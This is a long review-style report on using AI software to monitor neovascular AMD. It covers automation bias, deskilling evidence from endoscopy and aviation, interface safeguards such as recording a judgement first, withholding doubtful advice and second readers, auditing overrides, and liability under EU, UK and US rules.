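Trust was lowest when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the images. If the doctor formed an opinion first, diagnostic AI no longer scored significantly lower than descriptive AI. Many participants worried in their comments that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, which may explain this pattern.

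Trust was higher with descriptive AI than with no AI in this experiment, but in the first experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The group with the lowest trust score was still above the middle of the scale and only 0.3 points below the group with no AI, and those two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to follow the advice.

These findings may not apply to the 81-year-old patient. The participants had an average age of about 25 and imagined an unfamiliar doctor. Every scenario ended with a worrying result that required action, whereas she may hear that her eye is stable and she can wait longer. Schaffernak and colleagues think the type of AI support might have mattered more if the advice had been to do nothing.

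Participants also often missed the distinction being tested. In the second experiment, 189 of the 850 original respondents could not correctly identify how the doctor had used the AI, although they had just read four descriptions of it. Including them did not change the pattern of results. The order of events would probably reassure real patients only if the doctor explained it, and their reassurance would not show that the decision was any better.

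### Aviation's experience with lost skill

The patients in these scenarios assumed that the doctor could form a sound opinion without AI. Long use of AI might weaken that ability. Ophthalmologists and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department wrote *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), which draws on aviation's longer experience of the problem.

In aviation, the "automation paradox" is that automation makes most flights safer, but pilots who rely on it get less practice at flying manually and pay less attention to their instruments. As their skills weaken, they need more automation. One senior pilot called the younger pilots who depended on it "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route on their displays.

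Their main example is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots were relying on the auto-throttle to control the aircraft's speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to keep flying.

In Ong and colleagues' account, this was mainly an omission error, because the pilots did not notice their speed falling, rather than noticing it and lacking the skill to respond. A clinician who stops scrolling through scans because the report reads "stable" makes the same kind of error. Manual practice mainly addresses the other problem, loss of skill, as when a clinician scrolls through the scans but no longer recognises a small pocket of fluid.

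The paper proposes five practices for medicine:

- Clinicians would do a minimum amount of work without AI, and their employers would measure how well they did it.
- Trainees would learn to reason independently first, perhaps without access to AI until they were competent.
- Medicine would agree on what every clinician who uses AI must know about it, including how it fails.
- Teams would rehearse AI failures in simulations and have unannounced breaks from AI at work. European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years for pilots.
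- Clinicians would understand their tools well enough to know when to stop using them. Pilots who lose track of what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step until they understand the situation again.

The first practice would be a large change, because hospitals rarely test doctors' diagnostic accuracy after their final exams. Ong and colleagues mention the graders in Britain's diabetic eye screening programme as one of the few exceptions. A consultant in the Newcastle interviews said of junior colleagues, whom the service had trained on sets of images, that "we have not actually measured how well they perform."

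The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Patients vary much more than aircraft of the same model. Aviation also has strong central regulators, and automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, while language models have no certified limits. Finally, a pilot who flies badly by hand usually finds out within seconds, while a clinician who overlooks fluid may not find out until the next visit, if at all.

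### Two endoscopy studies

The paper's main medical evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later examinations, compared with about 184 if the earlier rate had held.

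The study was not randomised, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed over those months. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for factors that the researchers recorded. The 95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, may also be too narrow. It is about as wide as a simple calculation gives when it treats the 1,443 examinations as unrelated, but only 19 doctors did them, and results from the same doctor may be similar.

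A newer Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
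|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence intervals include a fall of about five percentage points in either group, which is close to the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. If unaided skill drops when the AI is withdrawn but recovers after a few weeks of practice, an average over the whole last phase would largely miss the drop. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were working in centres where AI had become routine.

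The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian one left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones an out-of-practice doctor is most likely to miss. Together, the studies make skill loss a plausible risk, but no one has established it yet.

### Skill loss in eye clinicians

Nobody appears to have measured skill loss from AI use in eye clinicians. The Polish study was the only direct evidence of it that Sánchez found in any specialty. In 2024, Hogg and colleagues knew of no published example of AI in routine nAMD care, so few clinicians can have used it long enough to lose much skill.

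Ophthalmologists disagree about how much skill clinicians could lose by using AI. In the Jordanian survey, about a third expected AI to reduce clinicians' skills, ranging from 22% of those with more than ten years' experience to 41% of residents. The Newcastle ophthalmologists considered reading nAMD scans a simple task that needs little personal practice. But the English clinics missed more than half of the eyes with active disease, judged by the reading centre's standard, which suggests that the task is not so simple.

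Clinicians could lose practice even if they remain responsible for every decision. The specialists reviewing home scans left most of them unopened in their study, and a clinician who did this for years would examine far fewer images.

A clinic could measure any loss of skill by hiding the AI's output at randomly chosen visits and having a reading centre judge the same scans. The study would have to be large. Suppose clinicians working alone detect 47% of active eyes, as in England, and this falls by six percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the study would need about 1,070 active eyes from before the clinic adopts the AI and the same number from after. If one eye in four is active, that means nearly 4,300 visits in each period.

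### Why one session is not enough

Most of the experiments described earlier gave clinicians AI advice for a single session or a small set of cases. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of such advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes as they use the tool.

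The paper separates four effects that a single comparison can mix together. These invented figures show the share of correct decisions by two otherwise similar groups of clinicians:

| | No previous use of AI | Six months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding today without AI | 80% | 76% |
| Deciding today with AI | 88% | 82% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here eight points (88 − 80). The habituation effect is the change in assisted performance as clinicians get used to the tool, a loss of six points (82 − 88). Their sum is the global effect of having the AI throughout instead of never having it, a gain of two points. The skilling effect is the change in clinicians' performance without the AI, a loss of four points (76 − 80).

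A one-session experiment would measure something close to the eight-point gain and miss the rest. It could also underestimate the software's value, because clinicians who learn where the software tends to fail may use it better after six months than on the first day. But if they see too many false alarms, they may start to ignore correct warnings as well.

A longer trial can still mismeasure the AI's benefit. If researchers switched the AI on and off at random for different patients of the same experienced users, they would find a gain of about six points (82 − 76). That is three times the true benefit, because the clinicians' unaided decisions have become worse. The Vienna-led trial randomises patients, so it could have a related problem if the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who has learned from the software where small pockets of fluid are often missed might also find more of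 them in the conventional group.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the clinicians instead. Some would always have the AI, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at different times. Comparing clinicians who have just lost access with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. Neither endoscopy study had a group that never used AI, so in both, an unrelated change over time could be mistaken for a change in skill.

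The evidence for this design comes from mathematics and simulations, and a real clinic would break some of the design's assumptions. It assumes that one clinician's use of AI doesn't influence another's decisions, but colleagues discuss cases and warn each other about bad results. It also assumes that the software stays the same, but an update could make clinicians' knowledge of its errors out of date. The design also needs many clinicians. The EyeFM trial had 16, and dividing them among six schedules would leave two or three in each group.

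## Designs meant to keep clinical judgement active

A clinic that buys AI software must decide how to display its output and what to ask of staff. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups remedies for over-reliance into two types. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. Others help people judge how reliable the AI is, by explaining its advice or stating how certain it is. A clinic can also hide doubtful advice or have someone check decisions afterwards.

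Little of the evidence comes from eye care, and almost none from treatment decisions in nAMD.

| Design | Mistake it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Anchoring on wrong advice | Compared with immediate advice only outside eye care |
| Showing a measurement, not a recommendation | Following a label without looking | Indirect, from animal X-rays |
| Stating the threshold | Misunderstanding "stable" | Untested |
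| Showing uncertainty | Trusting weak advice as much as strong advice | Disappointing, mostly outside eye care |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Following wrong advice | Experiment in hospital medicine; stored records in eye care |
| Checking scans and outlines | Acting on a faulty measurement | Stored scans in eye care |
| Second review of disagreements | Wrongly accepting or rejecting advice | Stored records in eye care |
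| Giving reasons for overriding | Careless rejection of good advice | Untested |
| Training on known failures | Following predictable errors | Untested in this form |
| Regular practice without AI | Loss of skill | Untested |

### Recording a judgement first

In this design, the clinician reads the scan with the AI's output hidden and enters a decision. The output then appears, and the clinician can revise the decision.

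The most direct comparison of delayed and immediate AI advice used X-rays of dogs. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight had to give their own answers before seeing it.

When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the answers in the immediate group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the answer-first group. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% where the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% where the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 90% for the answer-first group and 91% for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. (Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing at all would have scored 93%. The breakdown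 is more informative than the totals.)

Answering first also made people reluctant to change their answers. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560, although they disagreed with the AI about 1,300 times. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion than the group that saw the AI's output immediately.

The ophthalmologists who used ReVision also answered before seeing its output, but they revised their answers far more readily, perhaps because they had more reason to doubt them. Guo and colleagues found that a reader's confidence rose when ReVision agreed and fell when it disagreed, which could prompt a useful second look. Because every reader in the study answered first, it can't show whether that order helped.

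*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians using a customised language model for diagnosis, found no clear difference between having the AI give the first opinion and having it give the second. Compared with conventional resources, scores were 9.9 points higher when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second (p = 0.22 for the difference between the two orders).

The argument for having clinicians record their judgement first is therefore that it protects against wrong advice, not that it improves average accuracy. Where the software is more accurate than the staff, as in the English study, the errors clinicians make by rejecting correct advice could outweigh those they avoid by rejecting wrong advice. A clinic that adopts this design probably also needs a way to make clinicians reconsider their first judgement.

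The design seems to add little time. Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, though with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of a minute.

### Co-Annotator and the read-first habit

Some clinicians read the scan before looking at the AI's output without being told to. Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026, *Co-Annotator*) built an assistant for reading OCT scans for wet AMD and tested it with ophthalmology residents. It shows a coloured heatmap, trained on the eye movements of retina specialists, that marks where an expert would look. It also drafts an editable comment listing signs such as intraretinal fluid. The draft can use only 12 terms, which limits what the language model can invent.

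The researchers first tested the heatmap and the draft separately, the heatmap with ten residents and the draft with four. Neither made residents significantly faster while they were using it. Residents with the heatmap tended to form an impression from the bare scan and then switch the heatmap on to check that impression, which added a step.

Eight residents at two institutions then used both parts together. Each read 15 eyes without help, then 15 with help, then 15 without help again, and decided whether each eye was normal or had wet AMD.

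| | Before | With both parts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 83.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Correct diagnoses per minute | 3.40 | 4.76 | 4.02 |
| Seconds to reach a diagnosis | 10.8 | 13.3 | 7.4 |
| Seconds editing the comment | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Seconds per eye in total | 26.0 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Signs recorded per eye with AMD | 1.11 | 5.36 | 1.87 |

The rise in correct diagnoses per minute was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not (p = 0.094). Residents saved time on writing but took slightly longer to reach a diagnosis with help than before they had it. They were fastest in the last block, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to better viewing habits. Practice could explain much of it, since every resident did the blocks in the same order.

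Residents kept 85.5% of the signs that the draft suggested. Li and colleagues describe the residents' deletions and additions as active editing, and some clearly was. In the earlier test of the draft alone, residents deleted the false suggestion "hemorrhage" 71% of the time but left it in the other 29%. Nobody checked whether the other signs they kept were correct. When the researchers asked the model whether a particular sign was present, it was right 80% of the time, so a fivefold increase in recorded signs may include many errors.

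The residents asked to see the raw scan before any guidance, to have only two or three spots marked, and to have each suggestion linked to its place on the scan. The system they used let them switch off the heatmap, but the requests for fewer marks and linked suggestions remain untested. Li and colleagues call for a larger study comparing immediate guidance with guidance given after an unaided reading, a comparison eye care still lacks. The task in their study was also easier than deciding on retreatment, which requires comparing two scans of an eye already known to have the disease.

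### Measurements, thresholds and certainty

The veterinary experiment also shows the effect of adding a label to a confidence score. Its software gave each finding a confidence from 0 to 100% and added a red flag at 60%. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, 20% reported findings with a confidence of 55–59%, and 48% reported those just above the threshold. Among those who gave their own answer first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The findings below and above the threshold were different, but a few points of confidence can hardly justify such a large increase in reporting.

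A retreatment score has the same problem at its threshold. Scores of 49 and 51 from deepeye provide nearly the same evidence, but 49 becomes "watch-and-wait" and 51 becomes "inject". When Rothaus and colleagues lowered the threshold from 50 to 48.75, three of the 429 recommendations changed.

Showing only the measurement, such as "subretinal fluid 3 nl, previously 1 nl", without the label leaves the judgement to the clinician. No trial has compared displays with the label and displays with only the measurement in nAMD. A measurement can also mislead, as coloured overlays did in the experiment by Carmichael and colleagues. It can be hard to use as well, because even retina specialists may not be accustomed to judging changes by volume (*Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*).

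If the software does give a label, the report should include the rule behind it. That study counted fluid as present only above 5 nanolitres, so the 81-year-old's 3 nanolitres would count as no fluid. Under the English rule, her eye has fluid but is stable. A clinician could see that the patient is right at the limit from a line such as "stable: fluid rose by 2 nl, and the limit is a rise of more than 2". The line takes seconds to read, though nobody has shown that adding it improves decisions.

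Showing the AI's uncertainty is an older idea. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, for example, lists it among possible remedies for automation bias. The results have been disappointing. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays combined them poorly with their own views. In the Co-Annotator study, three of the four residents who used the draft on its own said a confidence score would be most helpful, but their preference does not show that it would help.

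Displayed percentages also have to be easy to interpret correctly. The deepeye report presents its activity score as a percentage, yet a score of 64 corresponded to an 80% chance that the doctor would inject. A clinician who reads that score as a probability would underestimate how strongly it predicts injection. "Doctors injected four in five eyes with this score" would be clearer, provided the clinic has checked the figure on its own patients.

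According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice take less effort than accepting it blindly. For a fluid measurement, a link to the slice where the fluid changed most might make checking that easy. The deepeye report already shows the slices with the most fluid, but the largest pocket is not necessarily the one that grew.

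### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, the software hides answers that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. The earlier calculations, in which software handed over its least certain cases, assumed that clinicians who receive no answer decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

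The participants were 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states, mostly doctors but also nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their task was to treat acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each condition has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

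Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, software scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them. This group had to confirm before continuing that the message could mean either that the software had diagnosed the condition or that it had not.

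Jabbour and colleagues wanted to study how clinicians react to withheld scores, not whether the software can detect its own errors, so they used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores for the study's 45 patients, and only about 10% of those were right. The results below cover only the decisions to which those 28 scores applied.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
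|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct (95% interval) | 62% (47–75%) | 50% (36–65%) | 55% (40–69%) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42%) | 41% (31–53%) | 42% (31–53%) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67%) | 55% (28–79%) | 41% (19–68%) |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows do not fit together exactly.)

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding it recovered five of them. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Withholding the advice removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI, a statistically significant increase.

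Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the software had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it did not. The conditions whose scores remained visible may also have come to mind more easily. Misses rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by two points among the 78 who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more doctors.

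One weakness is that everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or carelessness later in the survey could have added to the misses in both AI groups. Only the comparison between those two groups is randomised, and their miss rates were almost the same. The safest conclusion is that hiding the wrong advice did not reduce missed treatments.

This may not happen in the same way in nAMD, where the report gives a single answer and the software would withhold all of it. A wildlife conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite used this all-or-nothing design, and withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice. But if clinicians in a macular clinic read "no result" as "no fluid", they would risk missing fluid, the error that patients fear most.

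The German records allow a rough estimate of how much withholding advice could matter. In those records, 89 examinations had scores in the range that Rothaus and colleagues would have sent to a human, and 39 of them were of eyes that needed an injection. The software alone would have missed 14 of the 39. If doctors miss 14% of such eyes, the paper's figure for its routine decisions, they would miss about five. If withheld advice raised that rate by 11 points, they would miss about ten, and the benefit of handing over the cases would fall by about half. Handing over cases also does not help active eyes that score low enough for a confident "watch-and-wait".

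### Checking the scan and the outlines

A faulty measurement often starts with a poor scan, which the photographer can repeat while the patient is still at the machine. Many studies already set a minimum scan quality. *AI-Based OCT Assessment of Anatomic Response During the Loading Phase*, for instance, included only scans with a signal strength of at least 20. A clinic would need a minimum tested for its own scanner and software.

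The second check is on the outlines. Software could flag fluid marked outside the retina, or two scans with different numbers of slices. These checks might have caught the Newcastle errors that a reviewer could see at once. In the Vienna study of 17 eye professionals, two ophthalmologists checked every scan and outline by hand. They excluded one pair of scans because the images differed in size, but none for faulty outlines, which suggests that obvious failures are rare when the scans are good.

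In the German data, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.9% when Rothaus and colleagues left out examinations with poor images, or where the reviewers had needed older scans or the patient's history. A check applied to every scan would raise accuracy by less, because it would also reject many scans that the software had read correctly. In the study, the software had been wrong on all 19 of the examinations left out, and the reviewers had looked for these problems almost entirely in cases where the doctor and the software disagreed.

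Each repeat scan takes a few minutes. Some patients can't keep their eye still enough for a good scan however often the photographer tries, so the clinician has to read their scans without the measurement.

### Second readers and reasons

A second reader is the obvious remedy for the stubbornness that Fogliato and colleagues observed. Referral should be automatic, because the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were the least inclined to ask for help.

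The German study is again the best model in eye care. Its senior specialists reviewed each disagreement without seeing either answer, looking first at the current scan, then at the earlier scans and finally at the full record. This sequence can reveal whether a disagreement depends on history that the software never had. But the review took place long after the patients had been treated, so it did not test the process in a working clinic.

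The workload depends on how often the clinician and the software disagree. A clinic with 30 patients would send about five to a second reader at the German rate of 17%, and about ten at the English rate of 33%. If time is short, the four-cell table suggests starting with eyes that only the software calls active. About half of these were active, so a second opinion could change the decision in either direction. Reviewing disagreements will not find eyes that both wrongly call stable.

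Asking clinicians for a brief reason for each override is a less demanding safeguard. The list that Rothaus and colleagues used to classify disagreements would work as a menu: intraretinal fluid, subretinal fluid, pigment epithelial detachment, hyperreflective material, very poor vision, a bad image, a need to compare older scans, or the patient's circumstances. A clinician could choose one in a few seconds.

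Asking clinicians for a reason only when they override the software risks making overriding more work than accepting. A tired clinician may accept the software's assessment of "stable" to avoid another menu. Asking for a reason whenever the clinician's first judgement differs from the software's, whichever one the clinician follows, would remove that incentive. Nobody has tested either version in eye care.

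### Training and practice without AI

Neither general training in AI nor clinical experience reliably protected doctors in the experiments described earlier. Training on one product's known failures might work better. Staff could practise finding the software's mistakes on scans with a large pigment epithelial detachment, with swollen retina on a dim slice, or with the hyperreflective material that deepeye tends to underrate. The practice cases should also include correct advice that looks surprising, or staff may learn to distrust the software. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends similar simulations with deliberately wrong advice. It also recommends that clinicians pause to reconsider whenever the AI conflicts with their bedside findings. No trial has shown that either measure reduces errors.

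The usual suggestion for preserving skill is to work some sessions without AI. But where the software is better than the staff, as in services like the English ones, hiding its output for a whole session would leave more missed disease uncorrected.

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the software's output make an unaided reading at every visit and can still correct it afterwards. This may not be an adequate substitute for working without the software, because people who know they will see its output next may look less carefully. A clinic could test this by withholding the output entirely at a few randomly chosen visits and having someone else check those scans the same day.

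### One visit with these safeguards

The 81-year-old returns after ten weeks. Her scan shows 3 nanolitres of subretinal fluid, up from 1. The times below are estimates because nobody has timed this combination in a clinic.

| Step | What the clinician sees | What the clinician does | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan check | A scan that passed the quality limit | Nothing | None (a few minutes for the photographer if the scan fails) |
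| First judgement | Both scans, vision and history, with the AI hidden | Records "active, 8 weeks" | 5 seconds |
| AI result | "Fluid 3 nl, previously 1 nl. Stable: the limit is a rise of more than 2" | Compares it with the first judgement | 5 seconds |
| Outline check | The slice that changed most, with and without the overlay | Confirms that the outline follows the fluid | 15 seconds |
| Decision | Both answers side by side | Keeps "active", gives "subretinal fluid" as the reason and books 8 weeks provisionally | 10 seconds |
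| Second reading | A colleague sees the scans and history but neither answer | The colleague records "stable, 10 weeks" | 1–2 minutes for the colleague |

The patient has her injection and goes home without waiting for a colleague to give a second reading of the scans, because only the date of her next visit is in dispute. When the colleague replies, the clinician looks at the scans again, agrees that the change is trivial and moves the appointment to ten weeks. If no colleague were available, the clinician would have to fall back on the treatment threshold.

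The extra steps take the first clinician about 35 seconds per patient, or a little over 15 minutes for 30 patients. At the English rate of disagreement, the second reader would need another 10 to 20 minutes. The software is unlikely to save this much time elsewhere, so the clinic should treat the extra time as part of using the software safely.

### Auditing what happened afterwards

The easiest figure to collect is how often clinicians override the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that, in practice, radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. They therefore overrode about 16% of the positives and 3% of the negatives, but these rates don't show whether they overrode the right results.

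Two hypothetical clinicians illustrate the problem. Each initially disagrees with the software on 100 eyes and overrides it 30 times. For each clinician, the software is right about 66 of the 100, the same rate as for disagreements in the English study.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI, and was right to | 24 | 8 |
| Overrode the AI, and was wrong to | 6 | 22 |
| Accepted the AI, and was right to | 60 | 44 |
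| Accepted the AI, and was wrong to | 10 | 26 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 52 |

Clinicians A and B each overrode 30% of the AI's recommendations. Clinician A rejected 24 of the 34 wrong ones, while Clinician B rejected only eight and would have done better by overriding at random. A manager who saw only the override rates would treat them alike.

An audit needs four entries for each eye: the clinician's first judgement, the software's answer, the final decision and an independent verdict on which was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as starting with the right answer, receiving wrong advice and switching. Without a recorded first judgement, the clinic can't distinguish an error accepted from the software from one the clinician would have made anyway. Even with that record, if the first judgement already matches the advice, the clinic can't tell whether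 the advice had any influence.

The verdict should come from a grader who sees both scans and the history but neither answer. The quality of that verdict can strongly affect how much over-reliance an audit finds. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment with school students in which measured over-reliance was 15.6% with the original labels. It fell to 11.4% without the ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when an independent radiologist's labels also replaced the originals. About half of the apparent over-reliance had therefore come from doubtful cases and doubtful labels. The remaining images contained no false alarms by the AI, so all of the remaining over-reliance involved disease it had missed. An audit sample must include both false alarms and missed disease to show how staff respond to each.

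The next visit gives better evidence about accepting "stable" than about overriding it. If the clinician accepts it and the fluid has clearly grown ten weeks later, the interval was probably too long, although some recurrences are expected with treat-and-extend. If the clinician overrides it and the eye is dry at eight weeks, the earlier injection may have kept it dry or may have been unnecessary. Almost every cautious override therefore looks successful when judged by outcomes alone.

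The audit must also include eyes on which the clinician and the software agreed. Rothaus and colleagues rechecked 25 such examinations and reversed one decision. If that rate held for all 357 agreements, there would be about 14 shared errors, more than the 12 decisions reversed among the disagreements. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one reversal, but it shows how much an audit of overrides alone could miss. In England, 4.2% of the eyes that both the clinician and the software called stable were active, so a clinic would have to grade about 240 such eyes to find ten active ones.

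Eyes that the clinician correctly judges active but the software misclassifies as stable are even rarer, as the English data showed. No single clinic will see enough of them in a year to judge how its staff respond, so hospitals that use the same product would have to pool their records. They would also need to record the software version and threshold for each visit, since an update could change which errors staff have to catch.

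## Responsibility for following or overriding the AI

Suppose the 81-year-old's clinician accepts the software's assessment of "stable" and books her next visit in ten weeks instead of eight. The disease returns before then and she loses ten letters of vision. If she sued, her lawyer would want to know who decided that a rise of 2 nanolitres was too small to matter. Depending on the product, that would be either the clinician or the manufacturer.

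### What regulators approved the product to do

Regulators approve a medical device for a stated purpose, called its intended use, which can cover what the software reports, who may act on it and what equipment it works with. In The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026), an interview with two of the English study's researchers, Jeffry Hogg gives the example of the first commercial AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy. US regulators approved it for use with only one type of camera, because software can perform worse on images from a type it was not trained on.

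The OCT products that could monitor nAMD are approved only for decision support, so a clinic cannot let a photographer run the software and book every "stable" patient for a longer interval without a qualified professional making the decision. That professional is still free to interpret the measurements. Hogg and colleagues compare a fluid threshold to other rules of thumb clinicians already apply, such as starting treatment for diabetic macular oedema when the central retina is 400 micrometres thick.

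They argue that this freedom affects liability. If the device reports only volumes and the clinician applies the 1- and 2-nanolitre thresholds, the clinician and the hospital could bear more of the liability for negligent mistakes. If the manufacturer built the thresholds into the device, or let users set them, and included this in the approved intended use, more of it could shift to the manufacturer.

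Hogg told The Ophthalmologist that there is little established case law, but that "it could be argued" that a manufacturer would carry more liability for a device approved to recommend treatment. The argument is plausible, though no court has confirmed it. A clinician can still reject the recommendation, so a court might hold both the clinician and the manufacturer responsible.

Manufacturers also have reasons not to add the thresholds. Hogg and colleagues expect that adding them would change the product's intended use and risk, so the product would need new certification. In Britain and the EU, certification takes about 18 months even when the clinical evidence is ready. Until then, clinicians who use the thresholds do so on their own responsibility.

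The UK expert panel advises a shorter interval when subretinal fluid is increasing, and the 81-year-old's rose from 1 to 3 nanolitres. A clinician who kept her at ten weeks would have to argue that the rise was within measurement error, and should record that reasoning at the time.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The consolidated text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

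The supplier can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Article 14 requires a second person to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so a macular clinic that sent disputed scans to a second reader would be doing more than the article specifically requires.

These duties do not apply yet. After an amending law in July 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, places medical devices in the later group, which would include high-risk software for nAMD.

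The same law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, may also weaken the requirements that finally apply. It allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a sector's own law protects people equally well. It also softens the general duty on staff training. Suppliers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development. Neither version of that duty would be enough by itself, because trained doctors still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained errors.

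Article 14 also divides responsibility between those who supply AI and those who use it, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. In a macular clinic, for example, the manufacturer can display the threshold beside the word "stable", but it can't give a clinician with 30 patients more time to look at each scan.

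Holm and colleagues explain that an older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Official guidance applies this to decisions about access to health services. The human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clinician who approves a list of "stable" labels without opening the scans would probably not meet that standard.

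### American and British rules

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the software at all. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued earlier that month. It is not legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. Software for health professionals falls outside medical-device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

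- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports the professional's judgement and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that measures fluid on an OCT scan fails the first condition, so it remains a regulated device however clearly it explains its reasoning. A language model that reads only the patient's written notes could be exempt. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software takes a glaucoma diagnosis from the medical record and gives the clinician a prioritised list of treatments.

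In its 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*, the 2022 version warned that automation bias may occur when software offers one output instead of a list of options. A single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If ten-week and twelve-week intervals would both be reasonable for a patient with nAMD, a notes-based program that recommended only "12 weeks" would not seem to qualify for this exception.

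The change was partly a response to political pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions the law did not require. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

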